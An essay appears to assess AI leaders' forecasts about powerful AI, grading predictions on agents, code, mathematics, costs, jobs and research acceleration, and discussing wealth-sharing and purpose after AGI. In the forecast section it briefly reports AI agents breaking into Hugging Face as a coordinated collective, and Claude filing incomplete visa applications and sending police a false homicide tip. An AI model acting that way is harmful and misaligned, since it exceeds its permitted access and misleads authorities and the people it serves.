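Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. A thousand years in ten is the same average speed as a hundred in one, so his doubt was about how soon the first results could arrive. If a treatment needs five rounds of experiments and each takes four months, it will take 20 months however many geniuses work on it. But with enough laboratories, they could develop thousands of other treatments during the same 20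 months.

Clinical trials are a bigger problem for the forecast. In 2024 Amodei assumed that a drug could get through them in about a year. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit, and he noted that regulators had approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* put the typical time for a drug to pass through the American and European systems at seven to eight years, and warned that AI would overload those systems unless governments reformed them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that under the current rules AI is unlikely to contribute to drugs on the market by 2030, because the drugs regulators will approve by then are already in development.

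If each drug takes seven or eight years, 5 to 10 years is enough time for one generation of drugs but not for a second that builds on it. The forecast therefore depends on governments changing their rules as well as on AI, and Amodei had listed slow-moving institutions among the things that intelligence can't easily fix.

*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, includes the objection that Amodei seemed to assume 5 to 10 years of AIs only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, without arguing that progress would stop there. Amodei had argued in a footnote that AI probably would build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. That is a reasonable answer for cancer research, where progress depends largely on how fast cells work, but it is less convincing for a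 contest, where a small advantage can decide the result. By January 2026 Amodei was warning that whoever led in powerful AI might use it to build better AI and become difficult to catch.

### From a list of abilities to a security threat

In October 2024, an essay about what could go right with AI used the phrase as a label for those abilities. The definition itself compared the AI to "a smart employee".

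Four months later, in its Paris statement, Anthropic compared the AI it expected to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" that would appear on the global stage. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the same AI might bring "the largest change to the global labor market in human history". A state that governments negotiate with is rather different from a workforce that employers hire.

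In a January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million geniuses have appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He pictured a competent official telling a head of state that this was perhaps the most serious national security threat ever. Quartz counted 12 uses of the "country of geniuses" phrase in the essay and read it partly as a positioning statement by the head of an AI company.

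By June, Amodei was writing of a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses", double his earlier total. He assigned ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. He didn't explain how he arrived at either total. The geniuses now also worked for an existing country, because he was writing about the advantage of a nation that "possesses" powerful AI over one without it.

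Amodei copied his 2024 definition into the second long essay, so both essays describe the same AI. He already thought AI was dangerous in 2024, when he said that most people underestimated its risks as well as its benefits. But in the first essay the geniuses solve humanity's problems, while in the second a government has to find out what they want and whom they work for.

### A country or a piece of property?

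The phrase leaves it unclear what the geniuses are. They could be like the citizens of a country, which has its own government and interests, or like the machines in a datacenter, which the owner can rent out or switch off.

If the geniuses are a sovereign people, other governments will have to negotiate with them, and what they want matters most. If they are employees, somebody gives them instructions, but they can refuse an order, go on strike or leave. If they are property, the owner decides what they work on, keeps what they earn and can move all 50 million to a new task in an afternoon. Amodei's wording supports each reading: Anthropic's "new state", the "smart employee" of the definition, and a passage in the January essay about a country of geniuses "owned and controlled" by one nation's military. The word "country" makes ownership especially easy to overlook, because nobody owns a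 country's population.

It also suggests more unity than a datacenter necessarily has. When an AI company sells access to its models, one copy may draft a contract for a law firm while another fixes a bug in a video game. The copies have no common purpose, so they are closer to the staff of a very large temp agency than to a nation. They would become something like a country only if the owner put them all on one project, or if they began to pursue a goal of their own.

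Amodei's questions of January 2026 fill part of this gap. His security adviser would first ask what the country intends and whether it shares human values. Amodei admitted that the analogy isn't perfect, since the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". If they do follow instructions, he wrote, they are essentially "a country of mercenaries", and the adviser should ask whether terrorists could use some of them. The adviser should also ask whether a dictator or a rogue company built and controls the country, and could use it to dominate the world. Amodei's last two questions are about the indirect harm that even a peaceful country might do if it caused mass unemployment, concentrated wealth or destabilised societies by changing the world too quickly.

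The question about the country's intentions is about technical control. There was some evidence on this by September 2026, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". The question of who built the country and controls it is about control by whom. The question about unemployment and wealth covers only the economic side of public influence. It doesn't cover whether people who had lost their jobs to the geniuses would still have a say in how the geniuses were used.

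The question about the controller is also narrower than it looks, because Amodei's examples are a dictator and a "rogue" company. An ordinary company that built the country lawfully and did not plan to conquer anyone would still decide what the 50 million geniuses worked on, and the metaphor doesn't cover who could overrule it. Amodei took this up later in the essay, ranking AI companies among the actors he worried about. He wrote that they control large datacenters, know best how to use the models and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, but lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

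## How well had the forecasts held up by December 2026?

Two of the dated forecasts, Altman's about AI agents and Amodei's about computer code, had 2025 deadlines. Others were for 2026, which had a few weeks left, and some have until 2027 or 2030. The leaders rarely said what would prove them wrong, so each forecast needs a test before anyone can judge it.

### Agents and code

Altman thought that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. By the end of that year, companies were giving agents real work in software, but their output had not changed enough for outsiders to notice. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, lists the forecast as missed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help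 at 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. That is more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected, but it is still small, and it includes work done with AI other than agents. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Altman had hedged his forecast, and for one industry, software, it was some months early.

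In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by about September, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. His forecast was about code in general, and for the world's programmers as a whole it was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as missed. The forecast was much closer for his own company, Anthropic, which had handed much of its work to AI by June 2026.

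Even a correct forecast would have meant less than it seemed to. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. Programmers who used the agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

### Novel insights

Altman forecast that 2026 would bring systems that could figure out novel insights. AI passed a reasonable test of that forecast by a wide margin, finding things that experts in a field had wanted to know but had been unable to work out. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a computer-checked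 version of the proof.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Hassabis seems to have done better, since he had said in spring 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem fairly soon.

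He had also said that it wouldn't meet his standard for AGI because people had posed the problem, and that objection still stands. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check a proof, so success there is weaker evidence about what AI can do in biology. But it does count against a common doubt, which Todd had shared, that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small.

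### Costs

Altman said the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a claim that is easy to test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year, which is faster than Altman's figure. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

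Altman was right, if slightly cautious, but the rate varies a lot with the task and with how new the ability is. Prices fall 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. A business that relies on an older ability will therefore see its bills fall much more slowly than the headline rate.

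These figures are also prices, and AI companies may be selling at a loss. Nils Lehr raised this in a comment on the article and expected the curve to be much flatter once it included the companies' losses. The price per question leaves out the cost of having somebody check the answer.

### Two or three times as productive?

In June 2025 Altman mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He used this anecdote, which was not a forecast, as evidence that AI was starting to speed up its own development. We can test it by checking whether AI has made scientists in general that much more productive.

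*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours of work in 33, or about 1.2 times as much per hour. AI would have to save scientists half their hours to double their output, and two thirds to triple it. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, ran it with MIT researchers, so if the figure is wrong, it is probably too high.

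The heaviest users may gain more than the average, so the scientists Altman cited may well have been telling the truth about themselves. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours in a new piece of research if scientists used it to the full, with a median of 38 percent. Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. Altman's lower figure is therefore plausible for people who work mostly at a computer.

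Most scientists were using AI for more modest tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and after about a third of requests the scientist asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output.

### Robots and jobs

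Altman's forecast that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world was not yet due. Factory robots have done such tasks for decades, so a stricter test would be whether a robot can do ordinary chores in a building it has never been in. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how far humanoid robots had come.

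Amodei also warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years. Testing this means comparing the number of such jobs in 2030 with the number in 2025, and establishing whether AI caused any fall. Todd notes that the one-year mark passed in 2026 without large effects on employment. This is only weak evidence against the warning, because entry-level office jobs are a small part of total employment and companies can stop hiring graduates long before they dismiss anyone. Overall employment figures might therefore not show the losses for some time. The Carnegie Endowment, which places both Amodei and Altman among "the alarmed", says the dispute over jobs depends on when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about the first question.

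### Had the country of geniuses arrived?

Amodei's main forecast was powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. By his own definition, this requires all six properties at once.

| Property | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Met in mathematics, but not in most fields |
| Can use whatever a remote worker can use | Largely met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Met for hours, sometimes for a day or more, but not for weeks |
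| Can control robots and laboratory equipment | Partly met |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Met |
| Copies work separately or together | Met |

Some of the evidence for the second property, the ability to use the internet, comes from actions nobody intended. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a report that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how well copies can work together. For the fifth property, the estimate from a year earlier had already put the number of digital workers OpenAI could run in the tens of millions.

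The fourth is harder to judge. A model can send commands to automated laboratory equipment, but most experiments still need people. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping scientists much less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

On the third property, METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, with length defined as the time a skilled person would take. Most forecasters expected models to manage three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. This is fast progress, but 80 percent is a low standard for working alone. If a week's project consists of ten half-day steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, an AI that never noticed its mistakes would complete the project correctly only about one time in nine. Models catch some of their errors, so the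 true odds are better, but a person would still want to check the work before the end of the week.

The "country of geniuses" that Amodei forecast had therefore not arrived by December 2026, though his forecast ran to the end of 2027. AI systems fell furthest short on breadth and independence. These two properties matter most, because without them the millions of fast copies would be brilliant at mathematics but need supervision in other work.

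### Who was wrong, and in which direction?

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Some came from an article Todd wrote in March 2025, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Others came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. LEAP also collected predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events).

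The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

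That is a good record, but the rule allows for more delay than it seems to. If it also held for longer forecasts, something Amodei predicted in January 2025 would happen within two years could take six, until 2031. Todd also scored only a handful of predictions, several of them about benchmarks that tend to rise together.

AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, while Todd's numbers come mostly from benchmarks and revenue. Both results could easily be right, with AI improving faster than most people expected while its best-known promoters still overestimated it, especially its effect on other people's jobs.

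Todd considers *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, among the most accurate forecasts, but it predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put actual progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised that estimate to around 75 percent.

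### How the dates moved

Of the three leaders, Hassabis changed his forecast the most. In 2026 he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, and he also gave shorter forecasts of four years or less and then three. He mainly dropped the late end of his 2025 range, which was around 2035.

Amodei's forecast changed little. His January 2026 estimate of "one to two years" pointed to 2027 or the start of 2028, so it dropped 2026 as a possibility but kept 2027. Altman's forecast that AGI would arrive during Trump's term became impossible to score, because by September 2026 OpenAI was welcoming people to the "AGI era" while its president called AGI a spiritual concept.

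Outside forecasters revised their forecasts more sharply, largely because of one report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, the feedback loop on which Amodei's forecast partly depended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

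The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Still, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

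In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Five days after METR's report, their forecasts changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. The forecasters all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

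That second milestone is close to what Amodei calls "powerful AI", so his forecast date looked more plausible in November 2026 than it had at the start of the year. Most of the group's methods pointed to 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028. The methods are not fully independent, because several rely on Anthropic's figures about itself.

Some researchers had expected a much longer wait. In a 2025 interview, Ege Erdil estimated that the full automation of remote work, meaning everything people can do remotely, was about 30 years away. In the same interview, Tamay Besiroglu said he would take about five years, or 20 percent, off Erdil's estimate. Both men spoke before the progress of 2026, so their estimates don't take METR's findings into account.

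### Why the economy had barely changed

US output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter itself, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change.

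This is compatible with AI's achievements in mathematics, because a proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to measured output, at least at first. If AI halved the time needed for 5.7 percent of work tasks, it would save less than 3 percent of working hours, and the saving would build up over several years as people adopted the tools. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal economic fluctuations.

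Speeding up one stage of a job also tends to create a queue at the next. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI output. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

Then companies have to reorganise. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk about AI and jobs, describes this as the last and slowest phase of a technology's spread, and argues that it takes decades and has hardly begun even in software. It may take less time with AI, which can do some of the reorganising itself. But a hospital or a tax office won't change its procedures in the month a better model comes out, and it has good reasons to test the model first.

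Powerful AI could arrive in 2027, as Amodei forecast, while the economic statistics for that year still look ordinary. A correct date would therefore be little evidence that the leaders are right about what follows. Their most successful forecasts, on costs and mathematics, extended trends that their own companies could measure. No such trend shows whether governments will speed up drug trials or whether people will find good things to do without jobs, because these depend on laws and choices that people have yet to make. Altman and Amodei also forecast how quickly others would put AI to use, in agents and in code, and their dates were too early. Most other forecasters badly underestimated the models but correctly expected that GDP and employment would hardly have changed by late 2026.

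## What would life after AGI be like, and what would people do?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all expected AGI to make people richer and healthier, but they imagined rather different lives. None of them presented his version as certain. Altman said his depended on "good governance", Amodei described what might happen "if everything goes right", and Hassabis attached much the same condition to his talk of a golden era.

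### Altman's 2030s

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks shortages of both have long held people back, because people need intelligence to come up with ideas and energy to carry them out. Once machines can build data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity that runs it. He put the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, which costs about three thousandths of a US cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

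He expected daily life to change much less than the economy. People would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get richer so quickly that people could seriously consider policies that had never been possible. Some people might connect their brains directly to computers, while many others would choose to live much as they do now. He thought all this would probably feel manageable to anyone living through it.

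Most of the things Altman lists as unchanged are what people do in their free time. Losing whole classes of jobs would still change ordinary life, because schools prepare children for jobs, banks lend against salaries, and people choose where to live partly by where they can find work. In *Three Observations*, he also expected many goods to become much cheaper, while land and luxury goods might become dramatically more expensive. Families that owned their homes could do very well in that economy, but those that rented might have excellent medical advice and still be unable to pay their rent.

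### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei gave the most detail. He forecast that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He thought this might let doctors prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more. Medicine could also prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease, and cure most mental illness. People could control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, and the human lifespan might double to 150 years.

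Amodei supported some of these guesses by extending past trends. Death rates from cancer have fallen about 2 percent a year for decades, so he argued that most cancer was on course to be eliminated this century anyway. A hundred years at that rate would cut the death rate by about 87 percent, but a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. The trend in lifespan is weaker evidence. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century, mostly because fewer children died, and saving children does not slow ageing. He acknowledged the difference but thought the long-run trend might continue anyway.

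He was less confident about poverty. Annual GDP per person was about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" was for developing economies to grow 20 percent a year, with half the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. China's is about $13,000, which sub-Saharan Africa would take just over ten years to reach at that rate, or about twelve if its population keeps growing at 2.5 percent a year. The East Asian economies he gave as a precedent grew at about 10 percent a year. He also said that none of this would happen by default.

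Amodei was least confident about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace, since it helps both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. But if democracies kept the advantage, he thought AI could help dissidents organise, make courts less biased and help people get the public services they were entitled to. He argued that bad public services are a major cause of cynicism about government.

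### Hassabis's radical abundance

Hassabis told Perrigo that "radical abundance" would come from a chain of inventions. With AI's help, scientists would develop fusion power, far better batteries or superconductors, which carry electricity without losses. Clean energy would then cost almost nothing. Dry countries could desalinate seawater, and people could split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. They could then mine asteroids, though he thought the infrastructure would take decades to build.

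Hassabis argued that competition over limited resources, in which one side can gain only if another loses, is a major source of conflict and inequality. He said abundance would end such competition. Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody would still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that this would have to be dealt with through politics.

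The objection holds for anything that energy can't produce more of, such as a house by the sea. If Altman is right about the price of land, people might even compete harder for those things as everything else got cheaper. But people need clean water more urgently than a house by the sea, and free energy would make water much cheaper, though not free, because somebody would still have to build the desalination plant and the pipes.

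Hassabis thought the change might also happen ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, and he was still making the comparison in June 2026, according to McDowell. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this means ten times as much change within a decade. His dates for the golden era are looser than his dates for AGI. In June 2025 Burleigh quoted him as saying that people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, and that this would "begin to happen in 2030". The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need over 40 years to reach it. In February 2026 he put the golden era 10 to 15 years away, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*.

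### How would the wealth reach everyone?

In *Three Observations*, Altman suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use as they liked, or continuing to lower the price of AI until everyone could afford a lot of it. Either way, people would get AI rather than money. An allowance would be worth a lot while AI was scarce, because people could use it to earn a living or perhaps sell it. Once AI became as cheap as Altman hoped, the allowance would still be useful every day, but it wouldn't provide an income.

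By 2026 OpenAI was also proposing to share money. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents a set of policy ideas as a way to start a conversation about superintelligence. According to The Next Web (2026), they include taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start. The Decoder also lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners. In July, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had proposed putting 5 percent of OpenAI's shares into a US sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

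In 2024 Amodei considered a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but suspected it would be only a small part of the answer. In January 2026 he argued for progressive taxes, which take a larger share from the rich and which governments might aim at AI companies. He warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also suggested that companies might keep paying employees long after they stopped producing anything of economic value. He and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. He described all these measures as ways to buy time.

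In October Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. The investor Peter Diamandis (2026) writes in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* that the pledge needed the approval of Anthropic's stockholders. He cites reports that valued the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which would make the pledged shares worth $75 billion to $100 billion. That would be one of the largest gifts in history, but if the fund shared it equally among Americans, each would get a single payment of between $220 and $290.

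The shares could become worth much more. Amodei has imagined AI and related companies with a combined value of around $30 trillion. Five percent of that would be about $4,400 for each American. People who kept the shares and earned 4 percent a year on them would receive about $180 a year, which is too little to live on.

Taxes could raise far more. Amodei thinks AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Ten years at 10 percent would raise US GDP per person from $75,000 to about $195,000, and a tenth of that would pay every adult and child more than $19,000 a year. If Amodei is right about growth, the hard part would be getting a government to collect the money and pay it out. Governments would also have to replace lost revenue, because the United States now raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on wages and other personal income.

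The form of support people receive matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes universal basic services, where the government provides necessities such as food and housing free, and universal basic capital, where people own assets and live on the dividends. A government might restrict the sale of those assets, because anyone who sold theirs in a bad year would have nothing to live on afterwards.

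Most of these plans also cover only one country. A US wealth fund would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI. Of the leaders' suggestions, only Altman's compute budget explicitly includes everyone on Earth. Hassabis also wanted the gains shared around the world, but he had no scheme for doing it. In a discussion at Davos in January 2026, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said he didn't know whether the right institutions existed.

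### Directing AI

The role Altman most favours for people is telling AI what to do. In *Three Observations* he called AGI "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness" and expected determination, and a sense of what is worth doing, to become extremely valuable. For example, a teacher with an idea for a film about the history of her town could make it with some persistence and enough good agents, instead of a crew and a budget. Altman later joked that "the idea guys", people who had a business idea and wanted somebody else to build it, were about to get their chance.

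He also wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. He gave no calculation, but his claim about costs roughly implies this. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year for ten years, the money that bought one person's worth of thinking in 2025 will buy ten billion people's worth in 2035, which is more than the 2025 world population of about eight billion.

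The electricity required makes Altman's claim much harder to fulfill. If an hour of a person's thinking takes a hundred queries of the size he described, matching the thinking of eight billion people would draw about 270 gigawatts, more than half of the average electricity consumption of the United States, for a single user. AI would have to become millions of times more efficient before everyone could have that much at once. The claim is easier to believe if it means that everyone will have more help than they know how to use.

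It is also unclear how long AI would need people to direct it. The agents Altman described in the same essay needed a lot of supervision and didn't have the biggest new ideas, so a person with good ideas could contribute. A superintelligence would have better ideas than the idea guys. The teacher could ask it which film to make, and it might well suggest a better one than hers, but it couldn't make her want that film. People would still decide what they wanted, but this takes no special talent and nobody is likely to pay them for it.

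### Working for pay

Hassabis expected people to keep working for some time, often as managers of AI agents. He told Perrigo that agents might do the background research while a person had the idea and wrote the final article. He thought new jobs would more than make up for those lost over the next few years, but at Davos he called the period after AGI "uncharted territory".

Amodei explained why jobs might survive at first. Suppose an accountant spends 40 hours on a client's books and AI learns to do 90 percent of the work. She now needs four hours per client and can serve ten clients in the time one used to take, so her pay may go up if there are enough new clients. If there aren't, the profession will need fewer accountants.

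A professional can serve a hundred clients if AI does 99 percent of the work, but she has nothing left to do once it does all of it. Her value may therefore keep rising until shortly before it collapses, so good wages in a profession are poor evidence that the profession is safe from AI.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei thought people might still have an economic role even after AI could do everything better. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade if each does what it is relatively best at, even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI can draft ten contracts or check 20 invoices, while a person can draft one contract or check ten invoices. Checking ten invoices takes the AI half an hour, in which it could have drafted five contracts, while the person could have drafted only one contract in the time they need to check ten invoices.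 A firm with both will therefore get more done if the person checks invoices and the AI drafts contracts.

But the wage depends on the price of AI. An hour of the person's work saves the firm half an hour of the AI's. If AI is scarce and costs $100 an hour, the firm can pay the person up to $50 an hour. If AI costs 20 cents an hour, it can do the person's hour of work for ten cents, and no employer would need to pay the person more than that. At that wage, the person would earn $200 for a full year of 2,000 hours, even though they still have a comparative advantage in checking invoices and trade is still possible.

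By January 2026, Amodei was stressing this problem, writing that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them. At ten cents an hour, a person would earn 80 cents for an eight-hour day, less than the cost of running the payroll or correcting their mistakes. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade before those costs, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned.

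How long people would have depends on how quickly AI becomes cheap. In the example, its price falls 500-fold, from $100 to 20 cents. That would take about two and a half years at the average rate Roodman and Bye measured, about 13-fold a year, and four years at the slower rate they found for older abilities. A shortage of chips could keep prices up for longer, because companies would use their limited AI for the most valuable work first and leave the rest to people.

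Falling prices would also help workers, since $200 would buy more if AI and robots made most goods. Housing would probably be an exception if land became as expensive as Altman expected.

About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and when machines took over most farm work, people found jobs in factories and later in offices. Amodei bet "pretty strongly" against this happening again with AI. Farm machines couldn't do office work, but an AI that matches people's general abilities will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. AI companies also look for gaps in what their models can do and train the next model to fill them, often within months.

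*What will remain for people to do*, a paper on work after AI can do everything more productively than people, is more hopeful. Besides comparative advantage, it gives two reasons why people may still have work. People may prefer a person to provide some services, and they may insist that a person make certain moral judgements. Altman relies on the first reason in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he argues that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people and not very much about machines. Hassabis said that nobody would want a robot nurse.

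Amodei was less sure. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. One family's experience proves little, particularly when the family runs the company that makes Claude, but it suggests that people may not know whether they prefer a human or an AI until they have tried both. The preference for humans is probably more likely to last in some activities than in others. People still watch human chess champions, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, because they care who wins. Patients mostly want to get better, so they may care less whether a human treats them.

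A large market for human services depends on sharing the wealth as well as on people preferring humans to machines. If the only thing people can sell is human company, they can sell it to one another, but they will still need to buy food, power and housing from whoever owns the farms, robots and land. Unless those owners buy a lot of human company in return, everyone else will run out of money.

A society might insist on leaving moral judgement to human judges for as long as it liked. Amodei didn't want AI to replace judges either. But few people are judges, and the job would mean little if the judge signed whatever the AI recommended.

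### Finding a purpose

Work also gives people a sense of purpose. Amodei thought people were probably wrong to believe that a task becomes meaningless because AI can do it better. He pointed out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them. He said he spends plenty of time swimming, playing video games and talking to friends, which produces no economic value, and he wouldn't mind if somebody else were much faster at cycling up a mountain. He thought meaning comes mostly from relationships. For people who want to achieve something, he suggested projects that take years, similar to doing research, founding a company or trying to become a Hollywood actor.

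Amodei's argument works well for people who enjoy the activity itself, as in his mountain example, but less well for people who want to be useful, as in his research example. A cyclist wants to climb the mountain herself and doesn't care that a helicopter could have taken her to the top. A scientist who spends ten years looking for a cure wants the cure. If AI could find it in an afternoon, she would be wasting her time and perhaps her patients' lives. A founder whose product nobody needs would also be wasting her time.

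Some ways of being useful would survive because they depend on who does them. A child wants her own father at the school play, not a better-informed AI. Many people already get most of their sense of purpose from being needed in this way. But finding purpose would be harder for anyone who lived alone and had relied on work for company as well as money.

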